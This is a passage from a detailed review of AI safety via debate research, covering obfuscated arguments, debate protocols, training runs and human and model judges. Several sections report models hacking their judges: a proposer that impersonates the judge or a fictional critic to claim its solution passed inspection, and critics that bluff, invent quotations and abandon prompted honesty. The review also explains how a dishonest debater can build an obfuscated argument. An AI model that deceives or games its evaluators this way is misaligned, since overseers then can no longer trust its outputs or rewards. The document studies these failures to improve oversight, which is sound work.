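The saved copy in the third row allows a form of cross-examination. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged, the debater can defend the first count by naming 2, 3 and 5, or the second by naming 5 and 7, but both lists include 5. A copy questioned separately about whether 5 belongs to the second group can't adjust its answer to suit the rest of the debate. The experimenters could only approximate this with human debaters, but a language model is easy to copy.

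None of these changes dealt with what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a few errors that make the conclusion false. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater shows that it has factors by applying a reliable test for primes. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors, which are far too hard to find. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every smaller range contains no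 factor.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes and so distrust the argument. They were more worried by the physics questions, which included problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

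They also describe how to build one. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues for it, then repeats the process. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer, without ever needing to know which assumptions are false.

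### Why the judge can't spot these arguments

Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify obfuscated arguments. Length and complexity don't distinguish them, because honest arguments in physics can be just as long and can also fail if any one of many steps is wrong. In one honest argument, less than half of the tree of claims contained about 30 claims. Where the two sides finally disagreed, the largest gap in their confidence was roughly 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

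Asking whether the argument matches the debater's real reasons for believing the answer doesn't help either. An honest expert may know the answer from intuition built up over many problems and have to construct a different argument for a layperson. The expert may also sense that the opponent's approach is suspicious without being able to justify that to the judge.

Checking steps at random works only for short arguments or those with many errors. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 50 misses the error 95% of the time. A judge who finds no error has learned little, because a flawed argument passes this check almost as often as a sound one. If the judge has time to check nearly every step, the debaters could simply write out their arguments in full for the judge or a trained model to inspect. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, one can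 essentially trust only conclusions that that much computing power can verify.

Others had already raised the theoretical problem. The new finding was that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language. But the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so it is unclear how well hidden they were. Barnes and Christiano also saw the tactic in free-form debates, though it was less clear that it helped there, since a dishonest debater had many simpler tricks.

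### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the first debater write out every step. The second debater points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T, which is why the method is called "doubly efficient".

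They extend the result to human judgments that vary from person to person. In their example, one AI debater reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study for a clear methodological flaw. It estimates that 75% of raters would agree about the flaw. If the other debater objects, human raters look at that study, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

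This version requires that small changes in how people judge individual questions don't add up to a large change in the final answer. A number K measures this sensitivity. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² and doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with K = 1, the formula in the printed protocol still gives about 20 million samples for one disputed step. A second version, which the team checked by computer, uses different constants. The result describes how the number of judgments grows, but it doesn't provide a practical procedure.

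The larger limitation is that a complete argument in steps people can check must exist and be short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can take far too many steps to write out, even when a model reaches the answer in a few steps of its own. Recursive debate was attractive because it explored only a small part of the long argument.

It is also uncertain whether this kind of checking needs two debaters. The 2023 paper justifies competition by noting that the main theorems about a single untrusted prover fail when the computation consults a black box such as human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless presents single-prover protocols for such computations.

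### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is mistaken and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and at the end a human judges the last one. Alice gains if she got the direction right and loses if she got it wrong, and in both cases the amount depends on how far off Bob was.

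Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a human now checks it, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob hasn't found the error, but Alice can't gain by hiding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using a limited multiple of Alice's computing effort, can always find probabilities that she can't reliably beat. That multiple rises very steeply with the number of subclaims, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few at a time.

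The protocol has a cost for honest debaters. Bob can express a little doubt about every subclaim in a correct argument, and if the argument needs all of them, these doubts add up. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is altered with probability at most ε, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a measure of how fragile the argument is. The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. With 600 studies, 400 are favourable, and 100 of them would have to be overturned to remove the majority. If those 100 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being among them, and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. Compare an argument in which ten subclaims must all be true. One random failure gives each subclaim only a 1/10 chance of being wrong, yet the conclusion always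 falls, so ρ is 10.

Training on fragile arguments takes many debates. With d levels of subclaims, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power d. When Alice splits a calculation into halves, both halves must be right, so ρ = 2. Ten rounds of halving therefore need on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, as many as there are steps in the calculation. The theorem thus gives no efficiency gain on the example that makes recursive debate look so powerful. It does give a gain when evidence overlaps, so that a conclusion still holds without some of it.

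Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that empirical science may often have this property and mathematical proofs may not. They propose having software check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest. If the debaters can produce only fragile arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones. They consider this the safe way to fail. The guarantee concerns average rewards across many questions and doesn't ensure a correct verdict in any particular debate.

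The first version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on this protocol. The claim under debate was that a given answer to a question about a QuALITY story was correct. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models stood in for the human who checks the last subclaim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match those models' verdicts in each of up to 100 iterations and updated the prover every fifth iteration.

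Neither debater clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

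Guan and Hou conclude that rules which reward honesty in theory don't automatically produce debaters that learn to be honest. They also conclude that their failure wasn't merely one of scale, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The prover was updated every fifth iteration for at most 100 iterations, or about 20 times, and it hardly changed. Guan and Hou list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol prevents it. They say the results don't refute the theory, but the results do show that small models can't be assumed to meet its starting conditions, which are coherent subclaims and sensible probabilities.

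### Which test tasks fit the account

Many QuALITY questions fit this view well, because the dispute can be narrowed to one verified quotation. The image experiment with revealed pixels has a similar structure. Questions that depend on the tone of a whole story fit less well, because no single passage settles them.

Code fits this view when the program is wrong, because one failing input, like the one in the tree problem described earlier, is enough to prove it, however long the program is. When the program is correct, no single input can prove that, so the judge has to rely on the critic to have looked for failures.

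In the failed debates over logic puzzles in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the judge often ruled the wrong way even after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. These puzzles should fit the view best, because the false chain of reasoning contains explicit steps that the judge can inspect. But narrowing a dispute to one step helps only if the judge checks that step properly, which the 2018 proof assumes will always happen and these judges sometimes failed to do.

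When mathematics is scored by its final answer, a confirmed error in the reasoning is strong evidence against a solution, but it doesn't settle the question the way a failing input does for code. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. If the critic finds a real error in one line and the judge confirms it, the answer may still be right, because a later error cancelled the first or because the line didn't matter. To be sure, the judge has to rework the problem from that line or derive the answer independently.

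The judge in that study often could not have derived the answer itself, since the same model working alone failed to solve about a third of the problems. The critic wrote one critique of at most 150 words, and in some versions the generator wrote one reply, so the debates did not go through a long sequence of ever-smaller disputes. If the critic points out an error and also supplies a correct derivation, the judge can compare the two solutions, but it then has to check the second one too.

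This could help explain why Elasky and colleagues found larger gains on code than on mathematics with the same pair of Qwen models. But the code and math problems also differ in difficulty, in how many solutions are wrong and in how good the critic is, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkability. Kenton and colleagues' comparison of nine tasks doesn't isolate it either. None of the debate experiments described so far kept the problems and debaters the same and changed only how easily a judge could check the disputed step.

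An experiment could test this view by using one set of mathematical solutions and asking some judges whether the final answer is right and others whether every step is valid. If the view is correct, debate should help more with the second question, because one confirmed error is enough to answer it. Another version could present the same proof in large steps to some judges and in small steps to others.

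The closest evidence comes from experiments by Saunders and colleagues from 2020, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The 2026 paper also calculates when several small checks should work better than one large check for the same total effort. In its example, a person verifying a product of two matrices (grids of numbers) meets the required error limits with five small randomised checks, but not by multiplying the matrices directly. The paper assumes how demanding each check is for a person and didn't measure it.

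## The view that debate must be judged by what training on it produces

Although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, most of the experiments described so far scored verdicts on debates between models that had not been trained to debate. On this view, such experiments can miss most of the benefit. A critic may add little to the judge's accuracy at the start of training but matter a great deal later, once the proposer starts to learn which bad arguments the judge accepts.

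Three groups tested this view in 2026 on mathematics, code and puzzles, with judges that could see everything the debaters saw. Two groups trained debaters, and the third imitated training by selecting among samples. In most of their settings, a proposer that had to convince the judge despite a critic's objections gave correct answers more often than one that faced no critic. Their results conflict on how far debate prevents judge hacking and on whether the critic needs training.

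### Measuring the proposer instead of the judge

In a blog post that shares its title with the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team explains that only the proposer's first answer matters once the model is in use. The critic's role is to make the reward accurate during training. The team therefore measures success mainly by the share of the proposer's answers that are correct on questions held back from training. Researchers need an answer key to calculate this share, but they don't use it to calculate the reward.

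Earlier training experiments couldn't use this measure. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on QuALITY, they assigned each side an answer, so a debater had no answer of its own to improve. They reported judge accuracy instead.

Judge accuracy can be a poor guide to whether training is working. In reinforcement learning, a model usually makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that question. What counts is how much more often the judge accepts correct attempts than wrong ones. Take a proposer that is right 90% of the time and a harsh judge that accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is

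0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 95% = 36.5%,

which is worse than a coin's. Yet a correct answer still earns 25 points more than a wrong one on average, so the proposer learns in the right direction. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate and teaches the proposer nothing.

The DeepMind team tracks the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which an imbalance between right and wrong answers distorts less than it distorts accuracy:

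MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP counts the correct answers the judge accepts, and FN counts the correct answers it rejects. TN counts the wrong answers it rejects, and FP counts the wrong answers it accepts. Perfect verdicts give an MCC of 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth give 0. The harsh judge in the example scores 0.17, and the judge that accepts everything scores 0. The team treats a falling MCC during training as the sign of judge hacking, which it calls reward hacking.

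### Selecting samples instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and when one fails, researchers can't tell from the failure which part of the procedure was at fault. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, therefore imitated training with a more elaborate form of best-of-N. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique. This takes about 52,500 model calls and costs roughly $500 per question. A weaker open model (Qwen3.6-35B in the main experiments) read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

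The selection works from the inside out. The critic favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most, and the proposer favours the solutions that still score well after those critiques. Researchers can set the strength of selection separately for each side. If the proposer keeps the best of n random draws from a pool of N solutions, it ends up with the solution ranked r-th from the bottom with probability

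(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With a single draw from a pool of 50 solutions, each has a 2% chance of being selected. The top-ranked solution's chance rises to 18% with ten draws and 33% with twenty. The test is whether the solutions that become more likely to be selected are correct more often than the rest.

Some invented scores show how a critic could change the outcome:

| Solution | Judge's score with no critique | Score after a typical critique | Score after the most damaging critique |
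|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but fluent | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Without a critic, the wrong solution scores higher, so selection favours it. A typical critique puts the correct solution ahead. The most damaging critique lowers both scores but leaves the wrong solution ahead, so a better critic doesn't make the proposer more accurate.

The real results were similar. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems; miniF2F, which has math problems to prove in Lean, a language that software can check; and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles like those Elasky and colleagues used. Without a critic, stronger selection made the proposer's solutions to the programming problems more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic stopped this. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without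 a critic. On all three sources, choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one barely changed the proposer's accuracy.

A critic also adds text, so the group tested whether the proposer could do as well by thinking for longer. Debate did better than giving the proposer the same number of extra tokens on the programming problems and the puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the problems and puzzles and lowered it on the proofs. The pattern was broadly the same in a second sample of 30 questions, chosen at random from those the model sometimes solved.

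Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the question about critics settled. Selecting harder from a fixed pool of critiques makes the result depend on fewer of them, so the noise grows along with any effect. On some sources, the proposer was also nearly always right once a critic was present, which left little to improve. And the critics were weak for a reason that training might remove. They had no private reasoning, so they would announce several flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to be suspicious.

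The larger doubt is whether selection can stand in for training. Selection works on one question at a time and can only pick arguments that the model already sometimes produces. Reinforcement learning can discover a trick that works on every question and teach the model to use it routinely. A study of selection can't rule out such tricks, and the training runs produced several.

### Training against a small judge

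One of the two training studies used the harder problems in MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. A run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost about $250. The team compared two debate formats with two ways of training the proposer alone. In the first, the judge read only the solution. The team called this consultancy, but the proposer chose its own answer, so it corresponds to open consultancy. In the second, the reward came from the true answers.

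The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats produced a more accurate proposer than consultancy did, but a less accurate one than training on the true answers, as the team had predicted. When a copy of Qwen3-30B replaced Llama as judge, the accuracy curves for the four training methods were hard to distinguish. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly before training, so a critic had almost nothing to correct.

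The critics, however, learned to hack the judge. In the longer format, where the critic spoke twice and had the last word, the Llama judge's accuracy fell steeply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. In the transcripts, critics used emotional language to condemn every solution as incomplete or short of a proof. Some agreed with the proposer in their first speech and then denounced the solution in their last. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

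The proposer kept improving anyway. This is possible because a judge that rejects most solutions can still reject wrong ones more often than correct ones, as the harsh judge in the earlier example did. But if critics learned to get every solution rejected, correct and wrong solutions would earn the same reward and the proposer would stop learning.

These results come from a single run of each kind. The team had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and hoped for a positive result. It didn't train a proposer against a fixed critic, so the runs can't show whether training the critic contributed anything.

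### Training with a Gemini judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team used stronger models and harder problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which played both roles, and kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. The problems come from a proprietary collection and resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The model in training started slightly below the judge's own score of about 66% on these problems and soon overtook it.

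The proposer writes a solution, the critic reads it and writes a critique, and the judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both sides can reason privately before writing. The baseline has no critic, and the judge reads the solution alone. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the RLAIF in the paper's title.

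| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on the true answers gives an approximate ceiling. The share of the gap that debate recovered is, before rounding,

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

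The 45% is a rough figure because the ceiling comes from a single training run, and its interval extends about 1.5 points below the estimate. If the ceiling were that much lower, the share would be about two thirds, and if it were that much higher, about one third. The gain of 2.1 points over the baseline is based on more data, with three baseline runs and four debate runs. The team puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

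The results after the peak matter more than the two points. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't tell where the peak is and may train well past it, so a method whose performance levels off is more useful to them than one with a slightly higher peak.

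Part of this stability could come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. At any given step, the debate proposer had therefore trained less than the baseline proposer and had less chance to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning alone would not explain the higher peak. The team also matched proposers and critics from different stages of training and found little further improvement on either side after about 40% of the run, which suggests that the plateau wasn't merely a delay. A baseline with the same reduced learning rate would show how much of the delay in judge hacking is due to the critic.

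### How the proposer fooled an unopposed judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add remarks, in the voice of the judge or of a nonexistent critic, saying that its solution had passed inspection. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps, and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of examining them.

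These tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the reward came from the true answers, the proposer earned much more on the problems it trained on than on held-back ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. The DeepMind team suggests that a weakness in the judge is the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, a proposer could learn to fool the judge on every problem from even a small number on which the judge is easy to fool.

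Two simpler remedies failed. When the team asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, the proposer hacked the judge faster than before. The team also made the proposer write in short numbered steps, which should have made the solution easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell further than in the baseline. This is slight evidence against the hope that dividing an argument into steps is enough to protect a judge, although nobody in these runs was pointing out the faulty step.

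The DeepMind team writes that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questions whether this gap in strength is what matters. Wang trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, without a critic, using judges that were mostly larger than the model in training. Over 150 steps, a 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers to held-out problems to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Rewarding the 1.5-billion-parameter model using the true answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so it was able to learn more than it did from the judges.

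In one of Wang's examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to add up the pictures that three people drew. It worked out each person's number correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Across 12 pairings, how deeply a model fooled its judge depended on how well the judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones, though the pairings are too few to separate this from the difference in ability between judge and model. Wang ran no debates, but the experiment shows that a judge can be fooled even when it is larger than the model it judges, so a critic might be useful in those cases too.

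### The critic's word limit

The critic's reward depends only on the judge rejecting the solution, so the critic has the same reason to attack a correct solution as a wrong one. In its post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team accepts this and compares the critic to a motivated defence attorney. The critic may lie, as long as the proposer learns to write solutions that survive the attack.

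In preliminary runs, the team let the critic write critiques of any length. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tends to favour longer text. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over the limit. All the debate results reported above come from runs with one of these limits. The runs behaved similarly under all three.

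Under the word limit, the proposer did not develop its habit of impersonating the judge. The critic learned two main attacks. One was to point out skipped steps or unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. The other was to quibble about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. The critic also wrote in bold and capitals and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. It did this most at 150 words, where it occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

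This behaviour went against the standard prompt, in which the team told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way when the team instead told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, training on the reward still brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. The team calls this a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a motive that the model acquired in training.

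The limit also prevents the critic from explaining errors that take more than 150 words to explain, so it can't stop the judge from rewarding them. The limit restricts one way of exploiting the judge, but the critic still has the same incentive to do so. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that the critic will hack the judge in debate training unless developers restrict the players.

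### An extra round for a weakened judge

When Elasky and colleagues scored verdicts on debates between untrained models, speeches after the first critique made little difference. The DeepMind team at first found the same in training. Letting the proposer answer the critique did not help, because the judge was already performing well without the answer.

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly work out a problem for itself. Each added speech now helped both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy, which held up worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, training with the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but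 declined at about the same rate, and the team suspects that the rate matters more than the starting level.

The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluff, making up quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer used bold text, capitals and accusations of its own in its reply. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read both the critique and the reply than when it had read only the critique.

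The reply adds a speech, but it also means the critic no longer speaks last. In the Qwen debates, which were longer still, the critic did speak last and made a final attack that nobody could answer. The order of speeches may therefore matter as much as their number, but none of the three groups varied the order while keeping the number fixed.

### Why the two training studies disagree about judge hacking

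The Qwen study reported that judge hacking got worse as debate training went on, while the Gemini study reported that debate training reduces it. The results differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. The Gemini study compares debate with training a proposer against a judge with no critic, where the proposer does the hacking. The Qwen study highlights the judge's decline during debate training, where the critic does the hacking. A critic can suppress the proposer's hacking while introducing its own.

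*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of MATH, and the DeepMind team thinks this is why the other group limited its reasoning to 768 tokens per turn, which artificially weakened the model. Easy problems could plausibly make critics dishonest. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, only one solution in twenty has a wrong answer for the critic to expose, and the critic can win on the other nineteen only by misleading the judge. At the 75% accuracy that the Gemini model reached, one solution in four has a wrong answer, so the critic can win more often by pointing out real mistakes.

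The word limit is at least as good an explanation. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words per turn, while the Gemini critic could write at most 150. When the DeepMind team lifted its limit, its critic behaved like the Qwen critic even though the problems were hard for the model, so difficulty alone doesn't keep a critic honest. The Llama judge was also a much weaker model, and bluffing critics easily swayed the DeepMind team's weakened judge.

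It remains unclear why, with an unrestricted critic, the Gemini proposer's accuracy collapsed while the Qwen proposer kept improving even as the judge's verdicts got worse. The Qwen judge may have still rejected wrong solutions more often than correct ones, or the runs may have ended before the worse verdicts could lower the proposer's accuracy.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Arcadia Alignment found that a critic given only a prompt did as well as one under selection. If that held in training, developers could use a fixed critic, which would be cheaper and wouldn't learn to hack the judge. The result would also weaken the case for the original debate proposal, in which each side improves because the other does.

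The DeepMind team got a different result. In preliminary runs, a proposer trained against fixed critics did no better than one trained without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The team concludes that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both findings could be true. A fixed critic may be good enough to reorder 50 solutions from a proposer that wasn't trained against a critic. Over a long training run, though, the proposer can learn which mistakes the critic overlooks, and the critic and judge together then become another fixed target to optimize against. The evidence for both findings is thin, since one comes from 28 questions and the other from preliminary runs.

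A further experiment suggests that the judge limits what a better critic can achieve. The DeepMind team fixed the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could apparently distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge stuck to its initial judgment or because its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Elasky and colleagues' condition that the judge must be able to confirm the critic's claims seems to apply to training as well.

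### How much rests on the Gemini runs

The strongest evidence for this view comes from one team, one subject and a dataset that outsiders can't inspect. The judge and the debaters are also closely related models. Other researchers can repeat the general design but not the exact experiment. The most similar experiment, which used open models and public problems, produced a critic that hacked the judge.

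Debate's peak accuracy is only slightly higher than the baseline's, and debate needs more training steps to reach it. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how far accuracy would fall if training continued without an opposing debater, and on whether a developer has another way to know when to stop. A team that could check a few hundred answers by hand might stop training the baseline near its peak and lose only about two points compared with debate.

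The need for hand-set limits is harder to dismiss. The argument for debate is that competition favours honest answers, but in these runs it did so only after the DeepMind team had found rules that kept the critic from overwhelming the judge. Carro and colleagues, reviewing both training studies, call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge. The DeepMind team knew that its first rules had failed because it saw accuracy collapse on problems with known answers. The reward is a much less reliable sign of failure, because a critic that wins almost every debate might be hacking the judge or might be facing a proposer that is nearly always wrong.

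## Whether human judges and model judges gain on the same questions

Debate may fail to make a judge more accurate because of the task or because of the judge. No judge would do well on a claim that nobody can check, but a judge that favours whichever argument comes first would do badly on any task. Most of the experiments described so far used only one kind of judge, so they don't show which was the cause. Two studies gave the same questions to people and to models.

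### Claims about little-known technologies

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published experiments with 507 people and eight language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and exascale computers. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three speeches per copy. The debaters had no text to quote and argued from what they had learned in training.

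One pair of statements is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then decided they weren't viable. The honest debater mentions Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The dishonest one replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A person who believes that supersonic airliners never worked will probably start on the wrong side, so the experimenters asked judges about these general beliefs beforehand. They balanced the groups so that about half the judges held the right belief and half the wrong one.

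Each person read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose a statement both before and after. Two of the groups then discussed the debate with others, but the table shows their answers from before that discussion.

| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
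| Debate, later discussed with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The paper's main result is the 16-point rise in the second row (p = 0.028), but that group started unusually low for two-option questions, which left it more room to improve. The three debate groups together rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the true statement and 25 switching away from it. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The 92 people who only read a debate finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the sampling error for groups this size is about 15 points either way. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

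Among the 92, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% for people with the wrong general belief and from 62% to 70% for people with the right one. Debate therefore did more than make everyone doubt their first answer, since doubt alone would have lowered the second group's accuracy. But people who started with the wrong belief still did slightly worse than chance, and neither group's change is statistically significant alone.

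Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. After reading about the 1970s policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this condition scored 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the different question after it. The p-value for the second score against guessing is 1.0, which is no evidence of transfer. Without the heavy correction for the number of tests, it would still be about 0.14. They also argue that these people did about as well as those who answered the question under debate, but the confidence interval on that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are also compatible with no transfer.

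### The same debates with model judges

The models read each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped the second time. Most of them could already answer many of the questions correctly without the debates, and a judge that starts at 93% accuracy can't gain more than 7 percentage points. The last column of the next table therefore shows how much the number of wrong verdicts changed.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in errors |
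|---|---|---|---|
| People (three debate groups) | 48.5% | 58.6% | −20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | +30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | +45% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain (p = 0.044) and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline is not quite significant (p = 0.068), and Gemini 3 Flash improved from 14 errors to 8. Even so, the claim in the paper's title that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate is too sweeping, because GPT-5.2 removed a larger share of its errors than people did.

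The three small open models at the bottom of the table failed because they favored whichever argument came first, which has little to do with the questions. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second, and Gemma was right 68% and 27% of the time. A judge like this would also do badly on mathematics or code. Averaging over both orders removes the bias from the score but doesn't make the judge any better at weighing arguments. The experimenters found no clear order effect in Claude Sonnet 4, so its decline needs another explanation. Consultancy also lowered its accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, which suggests that it is too easily persuaded by whatever it reads.

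### Disputed claims about COVID-19

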